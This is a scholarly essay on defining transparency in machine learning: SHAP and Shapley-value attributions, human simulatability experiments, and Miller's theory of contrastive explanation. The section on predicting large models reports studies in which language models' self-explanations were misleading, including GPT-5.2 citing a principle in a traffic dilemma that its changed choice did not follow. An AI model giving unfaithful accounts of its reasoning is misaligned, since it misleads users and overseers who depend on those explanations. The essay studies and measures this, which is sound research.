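# How to formalise transparency in machine learning, and whether SHAP explanations can guide action

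## Models, explanations and the Shapley value

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted by a computer to past cases, that turns a description of a new case into a prediction. A bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a hospital may use one to estimate whether a patient has heart disease. The most accurate models are often so large that even specialists cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Research that tries to make these models intelligible is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes a burst of work on explanation in expert systems more than three decades earlier, after which interest slowed and then revived.

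SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is among the most widely used methods in the field. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method splits a single prediction among the inputs, assigning one share to income, for example, and another to age. The split is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

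Researchers disagree about what it means, in exact terms, for a model to be transparent, and about whether a SHAP explanation gives anyone a sound reason to change their own situation, correct the model or dispute a decision. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) observe that the case for Shapley-based explanations rests on both the method's mathematical properties and its fitness for the purposes that make people want explanations. A proof can establish the mathematical properties, but showing that the method is fit for those purposes also requires an argument about the purposes themselves.

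### A trained model as a function

Mathematically, a trained model is a function f. Its inputs are features, the quantities that describe a case, such as age, income and account balance, and its output is a number. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for loans, in which f produces a score or a probability. An applicant with features x gets the loan if f(x) is at or above a threshold t, and is refused otherwise.

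A training program fixes f by adjusting the numbers inside the model until the outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as it can make them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that correlation alone may be enough for this, so the associations inside f need not reflect causes. A credit model might give extra points to people with several accounts in good standing because such people have tended to repay, but training does not show that opening another account makes anybody repay. The score, the bank's decision and the applicant's later conduct are therefore separate facts, and explaining one does not necessarily explain the others.

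Some functions are short enough to read. Suppose the score is half a point for every thousand dollars of income, minus three points for every late payment. An applicant can check her score by hand and see that each late payment lowers it by three points. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a model this simple is the model itself.

Nobody can do the same with several hundred voting decision trees or a neural network with a million weights. In those cases an analyst runs a second procedure on the finished model to summarise some part of its behaviour, for instance as a list of influential features or a similar past case. Researchers call such summaries post-hoc explanations, and they include SHAP explanations. Zhong (2026) reviews explanation methods in *GFGE* and reports two further distinctions among post-hoc methods. "Local" methods explain a single prediction, while "global"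 methods explain the whole model; some methods work with any model and others with only one type. SHAP explanations are local. The general version of SHAP works with any model, since it only has to run f on inputs the analyst chooses, and Lundberg and Lee also give faster versions for particular types.

Lipton distinguishes between asking how a model works and asking what else we can learn from it, though he admits the two questions are not perfectly separate. He compares answers to the second with the reasons people give for their decisions, which can be informative even though nobody can see how the brain reached those decisions. He also warns against judging how understandable a model is by its type. A linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

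A readable model may be a bad model, but its reader can inspect the model itself. A post-hoc summary can be correct by its own definition and still leave out what the reader wanted to know about f.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning", and ten years later Zhong still finds no consensus on how it relates to explainability. He sorts the literature into three positions. Some researchers hold that a model has to be interpretable before it can be explainable, since someone who sees how it works can also say why it produced a given result. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that an interpretable model may fail to yield a valid explanation. Many papers, mostly surveys and applied work, use the two words interchangeably.

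Miller equates them openly. He borrows a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and he takes from Lipton the idea that explanation is interpretability after the fact. (His paper circulated as a preprint from 2017, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed Miller's final version in February 2019, so later works cite it under either year.)

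The meaning of "transparency" varies even more. Lipton treats it as the branch of interpretability that concerns the model's mechanism. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) instead makes transparency the broader concept, with interpretability and explainability as its two components. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of the whole system and its governance. So when two people agree that a hospital's model "must be transparent", one may want a shorter formula while the other wants better documentation.

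Practitioners, like authors, disagree about what explainability and interpretability mean. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Seven thought the terms were interchangeable, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model's inner workings, whatever the particular output. The sample is too small to establish how common either view is.

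Opacity depends on who is looking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) builds this into its definition of a black box, in which the computation may be opaque to the developers, the scientific rationale to domain experts, and the common-sense meaning to ordinary users. A formal definition of transparency therefore has to specify to whom a model is transparent, in what respect, and how anyone could check. Researchers have done this in different ways.

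### Dividing a gain among players

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for deciding how much each player should get when several work together to produce something of value. The rule uses only the set N of all n players and the value v(S) that each group S could produce on its own, with v(∅) = 0.

If the players enter a room one at a time, each can be credited with the amount their entry adds to the total. That amount depends on who is already in the room, so a player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order of entry.

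*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players, who can produce 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together produce 18, players 1 and 3 produce 21, players 2 and 3 produce 23, and all three produce 25. Player 1 adds 7 if it enters first, joins only player 2 (18 − 11) or joins only player 3 (21 − 14), but it adds 2 if it joins both (25 − 23). Player 1's share is the average of what it adds over the six orders in which the players can enter. It enters last in two of them, so its share is (4 × 7 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 32/6, or about 5.3. The same procedure gives player 2 a share of 50/6 and player 3 a share of 68/6, and the three shares add up to 25.

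A formula gives the same result by running over groups instead of orders. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i: they can line up in |S|! ways, the players who come after i can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders altogether. With three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. Player 1 gets 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3, which is 32/6 again. The weights always sum to 1.

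Why this average and not some other division? Shapley's answer was a theorem about four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players produce together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. (Rozemberczki and colleagues call this the null player property.)
- Linearity: if the players take part in two games and pool the gains, each player's share of the pool is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

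The average over orders is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Other divisions that look reasonable violate at least one. An equal split of the 25 gives every player 25/3, but the same rule would give a share to a player who contributed nothing. Giving each player only what they add on entering last yields 2, 4 and 7 in the three-player game, which totals 13 and leaves 12 undistributed. Lundberg and Lee extended the uniqueness result to explanations of predictions, which accounts for much of SHAP's appeal.

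The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because a game with n players has 2ⁿ groups. With thirty players, that means more than a billion values of v. In practice, software draws a random sample of orders or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

### Turning a prediction into a game

To explain a model's prediction for one input, called the explained input, with the Shapley value, an analyst treats the features as the players and the prediction as the gain. The resulting list of numbers, one per feature, is the attribution. To compute v(S), called the value function in this setting, the analyst needs to know what the model "predicts" when only the features in S are known.

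In Shapley's games, players can be left out of a coalition, but a credit model with ten features cannot run on only four. Somebody has to choose a rule for filling in the other six. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call this step non-trivial and trace much of the controversy about Shapley explanations to it.

The simplest rule uses a baseline, a reference input whose values replace those of absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) favour a method of this type in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. They define v(S) as the output of f when the features in S have the values of the explained input and all the others have their baseline values. The competing rules average over past cases, but differ in which cases they use.

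A small example is enough to see the whole machinery at work. Let a model have two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and let

f = 10a + 20ab.

To give the letters a meaning, say that a = 1 if an applicant has a steady job and b = 1 if she has a guarantor. The job is worth 10 points. The guarantor is worth 20, but only to someone with a job. The explained input is (1,1), an applicant with both, and the baseline is (0,0), an applicant with neither. Then v of the empty group is 0, v(a) = 10, v(b) = 0 and v(ab) = 30. Two features can enter in two orders:

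| Order of entry | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 10 | 20 |
| b, then a | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

So a gets 20, b gets 10, and together they account for the 30 points between the baseline and the explained input.

The axioms lead to the same numbers without using orders. The function f is the sum of two games, 10a and 20ab. In the first, b makes no difference, so by the dummy axiom it gets 0 and by efficiency a gets 10. In the second, a and b play identical parts, so by symmetry they share the 20 equally. By linearity, the values for f are the sums of these results, which are 10 + 10 = 20 for a and 0 + 10 = 10 for b. These are the only values that satisfy all four axioms for this game with this baseline.

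The attribution of 10 to b, having a guarantor, is the average of two effects. Removing the guarantor from this applicant lowers her score from 30 to 10, a loss of 20. Giving a guarantor to the baseline applicant, who has no job, leaves the score at 0. The attribution is part of a fair division of the 30 points in Shapley's sense, but no change to b moves anyone's score by 10. Someone who reads it as the value of having a guarantor will be wrong by 10 points, too low for an applicant with a job and too high for one without.

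The gap comes from the term 20ab, in which the effect of one feature depends on the other (statisticians call this an interaction). In a linear model there are no such terms and the gap disappears. Let

f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + c

where each β is a fixed coefficient and c is a constant. This time fill in the absent features with the marginal value function: average the model's output over the whole data set for those features, and ignore any link between them and the known ones. Write μᵢ for the average of feature i. As long as feature i is absent it contributes βᵢμᵢ to v, and as soon as it is known it contributes βᵢxᵢ. Its entry therefore raises v by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), whoever is already in the room. The average of a constant is that constant, so

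φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for statistically independent features, and Chen and colleagues state the same formula for the marginal rule, which they call "interventional". In one of their examples, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature has mean 0, and the explained input is (1,1,1), so the attributions are 1, 2 and 3.

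In the linear case, the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee state the result with the constant c as the starting point to which the attributions are added, but the sum is correct only if the starting point is the average prediction. The two are equal when the feature averages, weighted by their coefficients, sum to 0, as in the example with means of 0.

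For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is how much the output would fall if that feature returned to its average and the others stayed the same. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives this interpretation and adds that it is exact only for linear models. If a model adds half a point for every $1,000 of income and the average income is $40,000, an applicant who earns $50,000 gets +5 for income. But an applicant who earns $40,000 gets 0, even though another $1,000 would raise either applicant's score by the same half point.

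### What someone might do with an explanation

Zhong begins with a loan applicant whom an automated system has turned down. She wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what she could change. An explanation is actionable if it supports a justified choice of what to do. Even in this example, the applicant might do several things, and they require different evidence.

The applicant may simply want the loan next time. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change that a person can make and that turns an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. A typical question, from Günther and colleagues, is whether earning more would be enough. To answer it, she has to know how f behaves at inputs other than her own and which features she can change. Recourse works if the score crosses the threshold, so the only facts about the real world that matter are which changes she can make.

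The borrower or the bank may instead care about repayment itself, and improving the real outcome is a different aim from improving the prediction. In Lipton's example, a person who regularly asks for higher credit limits while spending the same as before lowers her debt ratio, one of the features in American credit scoring. This improves her score without improving her ability to pay a debt. Similarly, lowering a patient's predicted risk of disease is useful only if the disease also becomes less likely. Whether the real outcome improves is a causal question about bodies or household budgets, and even complete knowledge of f is not enough to answer it.

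Explanations can also help a model's developer, and Lundberg and Lee list insight into how a model might be improved as one reason to interpret it. Lipton retells a case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the care that had kept them alive. A developer who notices that asthma lowers the predicted risk has a reason to investigate before that happens. The developer needs to know what f relies on, and enough medicine to see that something is wrong, but not what any patient could change.

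Finally, the applicant may think the refusal was wrong and want to contest it. Lipton argues that the explanation must then contain claims that could turn out to be false, and that there must be some way to challenge them and to revise the decision if they are. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* calls the ability to challenge a model's output contestability, a term it takes from writing on the ethics and governance of clinical AI. Günther and colleagues note that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right, under certain circumstances, to clear and meaningful explanations. Suppose our applicant learns that five late payments counted against her, but she has never paid late. She needs the bank to correct its records, not a forecast of how her score would respond to better habits. Features that nobody can change, such as age, are useless for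 recourse but can matter a great deal here, since their presence in the explanation may be what she objects to.

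## Transparency as something people can do with a model

One way to define a model's transparency precisely is as the degree to which a given group of people can perform a given task with it, such as working out which score it will give an applicant. Researchers can then measure transparency with a test that has right and wrong answers, without having to decide whether the model's formula looks simple.

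### Simulatability and how to test it

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand a model's mechanism: the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency), the individual features and parameters (decomposability), and the model as a whole (simulatability). Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human thought keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

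He also points out that a decision tree can be large even when each prediction uses only a few of its nodes. A tree may have thousands of nodes, while a single applicant passes through only a dozen from root to leaf. Somebody could then work out that applicant's result by hand without being able to take in the whole tree.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no specific protocol for measuring transparency as Lipton defines it. Its survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study it cites measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. Other researchers control the size of the model instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's three levels, caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

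Whether such a cap achieves its purpose depends on the people who use the model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it, and proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most direct, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the model's help. A cheaper option gives laypeople a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The cheapest involves no people and scores the model by a formal proxy, such as the number of features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

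Later researchers have used two of their simplified tasks heavily. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. The term "counterfactual simulation" has since gained a second meaning. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses it for predicting the output after somebody else has changed the input. For a loan applicant, the original task is to answer "what would get me the loan?", and the newer one is to answer "would I get it if I earned $5,000 more?". The original task is harder because she has to find the change herself.

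### An experiment with three kinds of model

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simplified tasks on people and used the results to check a proxy. (Slack is also first author of a different 2019 paper, on misleading explanations.) They call a model locally interpretable if people can do both of the following:

- Simulatability: given an input x, run the model without a computer doing it for them and get the correct output f(x).
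- "What if" local explainability: given x and f(x), work out f(x′) for a slightly changed input x′.

Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a high risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct and argue about how much it would change if a fact about the client were slightly different.

They trained decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks on four synthetic data sets with two, three or five features, so that participants could not rely on knowledge of medicine or credit. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1, participants used a worksheet to multiply each feature by its coefficient, add up the products and put the total into a final formula. They answered yes if the result was at least 0.5.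 The network's worksheet repeated this kind of calculation for every node. The paper describes a network with one hidden layer of three nodes, although the sample worksheet has two sets of three nodes before the final sum.

In the second task, participants saw a changed input. For the logistic regression and the network, they could see the figures they had entered earlier but had no blanks to fill in, which discouraged them from running the model again. Half of the correct answers were yes, and half of the changes flipped the model's output, so a person who guessed, or who assumed that the change made no difference, would be right about 50% of the time.

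Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online, each of whom worked with all three kinds of model. They analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried. The numbers who answered correctly were:

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
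| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Two independent guesses would both be right about a quarter of the time. Slack and colleagues conclude that the trees and logistic regressions are locally interpretable. They do not conclude the same about the networks, because they could not distinguish the 499 correct answers on the changed input from chance.

This standard is easy to meet. A model passes if people reliably beat 50% on each task, and the logistic regression passes even though more than half of the participants got at least one of its two questions wrong. Whether the network passes also depends on a statistical correction. Slack and colleagues considered 28 tests and multiplied every p-value by 28 to limit false positives. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from chance if everybody had been guessing.) The network's corrected p-value of 0.78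 was about 0.03 before the correction, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that people did worse on the changed input with the network than with the other two models is much stronger than the evidence that they were guessing.

Some of the failures may have been arithmetic slips carried over from the first task. Of the 556 people who got the network's first output right, 337 (61%) also got the second right, compared with 162 (43%) of the 374 who got the first wrong. Under the definition of "what if" explainability, a person knows the model's original prediction, but these participants had only their own earlier working, including any mistakes.

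### Counting operations

Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so Slack and colleagues replaced them with a proxy that a computer could calculate: the number of operations needed to run the model on a given input. In a tree, each branching takes three operations: one to fetch a value, one to check whether the node is a leaf, and one to make the comparison. In their example, an input that reached its leaf after five branchings needed 17 operations, and another input to the same tree needed 32 after ten. For trees, the proxy therefore measures the length of the calculation, not the size of the whole model.

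Before the study, the researchers registered two predictions: as the count rose, people would take longer and make more mistakes. People did take longer with all the models. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network, which rules out simulating one when time is short. Mistakes clearly increased only for decision trees. Accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks, although the paper's abstract reports the decline without limiting it to trees.

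Slack and colleagues suggest several reasons. The counts for logistic regressions and networks covered a narrower range than those for trees, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets, which would hide any effect of length. They also cite a 2018 study by Lage and colleagues, who found a similar result for decision sets, another type of model. More complex logic made people slower but was not significantly related to their accuracy. On this evidence, the operation count is a fair guide to how much effort a model takes to follow, but it is a poor guide to accuracy except in trees.

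People consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues say this could mean that users struggle beyond about 100 operations. But they tested no decision tree or logistic regression of that size, so they cannot tell whether the length of the calculation or the type of model caused the failures.

### What the tasks leave out

Slack and colleagues accept that their worksheet tasks are artificial but defend them as a lower bound, arguing that if people cannot do even this much with a model, nobody should call it locally interpretable. This argument justifies drawing conclusions from failures more than from successes. A participant could fill in every blank correctly just by following the instructions, and still have no idea which inputs lead to a favourable prediction.

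I also question the lower bound, or at least a strict reading of it, because an applicant who can't compute her score may still know that each late payment reduces it, and so have a good reason to pay on time.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An x-ray helps a doctor find a fracture without giving her a general understanding of the patient's health, and they want researchers to test each explanation method on a similarly narrow use. On this view, a simulation score, which measures how well people predict a model's outputs, covers one ability among several. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) takes this approach, asking participants both to predict an AI's decisions in 20 test trials and to describe the pattern they thought it was using.

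People who can predict what a model will do may still use it badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the main design, some participants saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" model) and others did not (the "black box"), and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any differences came from how the model was presented.

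In the first two experiments, people were best at simulating the clear model with two features, which in the New York version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. They were worst at simulating the clear model with eight features. Even people who saw only earlier predictions, and no coefficients, did better. Participants followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although following either would have improved their estimates.

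The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference did not appear in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth experiment, but essentially disappeared among participants who saw a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from information overload, because people who are busy with the coefficients may not notice that an apartment is unusual.

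A defender of transparency can reply that a one-line warning removed the harm, and that the researchers themselves had used the coefficients to find the model's weakness. They saw that it gave too much weight to extra bathrooms and designed the test apartment accordingly. Still, simulating a model and catching its errors are different tasks that need to be measured separately.

Another objection is that the test cannot rank large models, because they all fail it by construction. Lipton's warning about oversized linear models suggests that he would accept this result. Doshi-Velez and Kim's tasks offer an alternative, because the explanation given to a person may be the model itself or a post-hoc summary of it. Researchers can therefore measure how much a summary helps people predict the output of a model they could never run themselves, and the score then applies to the model and the explanation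 together.

### Predicting models too large to run by hand

The experiments of 2018 and 2019 used models with at most eight features. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes, and explained each network with a simpler approximation, either a list of weights or a decision tree. In their main study, 340 people completed 27,600 trials. Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms. The advantage of trees in Slack and colleagues' experiment therefore does not always hold. People were also worse at finding a change that would flip a network's prediction than at working out what the network would predict.

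People may learn to predict an approximation of a model without learning to predict the original. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants inferred which move a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree approximates a policy that a computer learned by trial and error, but the study scored the answers against the tree's choices. High accuracy would show that people can infer the tree's choices, but not how well those choices match the policy's.

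Explanations of a large language model's answers are often text that the model itself generates. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. They saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 or 15 more correct answers out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. The sample is small, but these results suggest that confidence can rise without a similar gain in accuracy, which is a reason to measure accuracy rather than ask people whether they feel they understand.

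Most of the recent work at scale replaces the people with other language models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation given for the first. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

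(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 78%, for example, is a gain of 8/30, or about 27%. The measured gains ran from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it chose to swerve.

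These scores are proxies in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, so they need checking against people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies using a trained substitute for human predictors by citing a correlation between simulatability and human ratings of usefulness. Hong and Roth's results are less encouraging. Their language-model judge gave the same yes/no predictions as people only about 60% of the time. Averaged over the types of question, explanations improved the judges' accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the human participants, who saw a smaller set of questions.

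In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) identify one way such scores can mislead. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Given only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70% on several data sets, and explanations added little. The researchers think the language models mostly solve the task themselves and happen to share many of the classifier's mistakes.

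Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, which revealed what each label stood for. It outscored every concept-based method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a dummy in every test with hidden labels and drawing more of the test cases from the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the right answer doesn't help predict the classifier's output.

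## Transparency as an answer to a person's question

A refused loan applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down, and may have no interest in predicting the model's output. Miller judges an explanation by how well it answers such a question. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

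Miller borrows his definition of interpretability from Biran and Cotton, who define it as a degree of understanding. That suggests a quantity, but Miller gives no formula for calculating it, so nobody can use his paper to score a model's transparency. A designer can use the paper's criteria for a good explanation to check whether one answers the question the person asked, cites the few causes that matter to her, and leaves out what she already knows.

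### How people explain things to each other

Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where Q, the foil, is what they expected instead and often leave unspoken. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. Our applicant may be comparing her refusal with an approval, with her neighbour's approval or with her own approval last year, and each comparison can have a different answer.

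Some of the evidence comes from experiments on categories, in which Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The first group mentioned more features overall, while the second concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and then want an unbroken chain of causes. But they agree that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, as a refusal often does.

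The second finding is that people select a few causes from many. For an experiment, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car. Hilton counted over 20 events and 30 causes in it. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to complete a sentence beginning "if only". In versions where Mr Jones took an unusual route home, people tended to imagine him taking his usual one, and where he left early, they tended to imagine him leaving at his normal time. When asked to imagine being the teenager's family, they more often changed what the teenager did. So which causes people select depends on what was unusual and on whose side they take.

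In one experiment in the survey, however, Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and complete a song recommender's explanations were and measured what participants understood about the system. Participants understood it most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, although the benefit was less worth the effort. A short, selected explanation may therefore suit the applicant, while the developer who has to repair the model needs a long one.

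Miller's third finding is that citing probabilities seldom improves an explanation. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam wants to know what caused her mark, so she will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. People also give probability too little weight when they choose between explanations. Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. They tended to prefer the single disease, even when the figures made the combination more likely, though the preference was weaker in those cases. It weakened further when Lombrozo stated the probability of the combination outright.

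This last result shows people making a mistake. A doctor who reasoned like Lombrozo's participants would choose the less likely diagnosis, so a designer needs a further reason to imitate them. Miller himself treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

The fourth finding is that explanation is social, in that the explainer adapts it to what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Participants who believed their partner already knew about George talked about the circumstances, and those who believed their partner knew the circumstances talked about George. Too much information can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict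 his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made both predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared in a later study in which participants knew the facts had been picked at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are told things for a reason. Similarly, a bank that sends an applicant forty SHAP values, most of them close to zero, could lead the applicant to give too little weight to the few that matter.

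These experiments are about fights, accidents, illnesses and exam results, and most of them predate the current methods of explainable AI. To connect them with machines, Miller cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them as from people. That seems plausible for a robot that moves around a room, but less obvious for a credit score, which an applicant may regard as a calculation. The contrastive finding applies to machines most easily, because "why was I refused rather than approved?" makes sense whether a person or a machine made the decision.

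### Contrastive explanation in formal terms

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, defined the idea of contrast using structural causal models, which Halpern and Pearl had used to define causes. Such a model is a set of variables and the functions that determine their values from one another. A "situation" is the model together with the outside facts it starts from. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if changing the event while holding suitable other variables at their actual values would have prevented the outcome, and if the event has no superfluous parts.

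From the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) Miller takes the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Let X be a set of variables, with actual values x and alternative values y. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is then a contrastive cause of P rather than Q if:

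1. X = x is an actual cause of P, or part of one.
2. Q is false in the actual situation.
3. Under some hypothetical setting of the model's variables, X = y is an actual cause of Q, or part of one.
4. Every variable in X has different values in x and y.
5. No larger set of variables satisfies the first four conditions.

Miller's example is a program that identifies small animals from five features. It has a table of known types and answers "unknown" for any combination outside the table. Two of its rows are:

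| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels an image as a bee. Each of the five features is an actual cause of that label, because changing any one of them would change the label. But if someone asks why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", the legs and eyes fail the fourth condition, which leaves two contrastive causes, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨4 wings, 2 wings⟩. Somebody who knows only the number of wings can still correctly answer that the animal has four wings instead of two.

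Changing only one of the features in that answer may not produce the other label. An animal with a stinger and two wings matches neither row, so the program would call it unknown. Miller proves that the outcome changes from P to Q if all the contrastive causes switch to their alternative values together, provided they are consistent with one another. In the example, the animal would have to lose both the stinger and the extra wings.

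Whether a contrastive cause is also a contrastive explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Let K be the set of situations that she considers possible. She must already accept that P happened and Q did not. The pair of actual and alternative values must be a contrastive cause in every situation in K where X = x holds, and it must contain nothing superfluous. (Miller uses a looser notion of cause here that allows superfluous parts, so the definition excludes them separately.) The pair must also tell her something new, so X = x has to be true in some of the situations in K and false in others, with a similar condition for the alternative values. Suppose the program answers "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg, and the listener knows about its eyes and its lack of a stinger but not how many legs it has. The explanation for "unknown" rather than "spider" is then ⟨7 legs, 8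 legs⟩, but this would not explain anything to someone who already knew the number of legs.

The definition covers contrast, and K captures part of the social finding. It covers selection only partly, because it doesn't reflect people's preference for unusual causes over ordinary ones. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that Miller's version also inherits faults from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and that the listener considers every combination possible, including neither. The original definition yields no explanation of the fire, because it requires the listener to be certain already that there was a fire. Halpern's later version accepts the lightning and the match as separate explanations.

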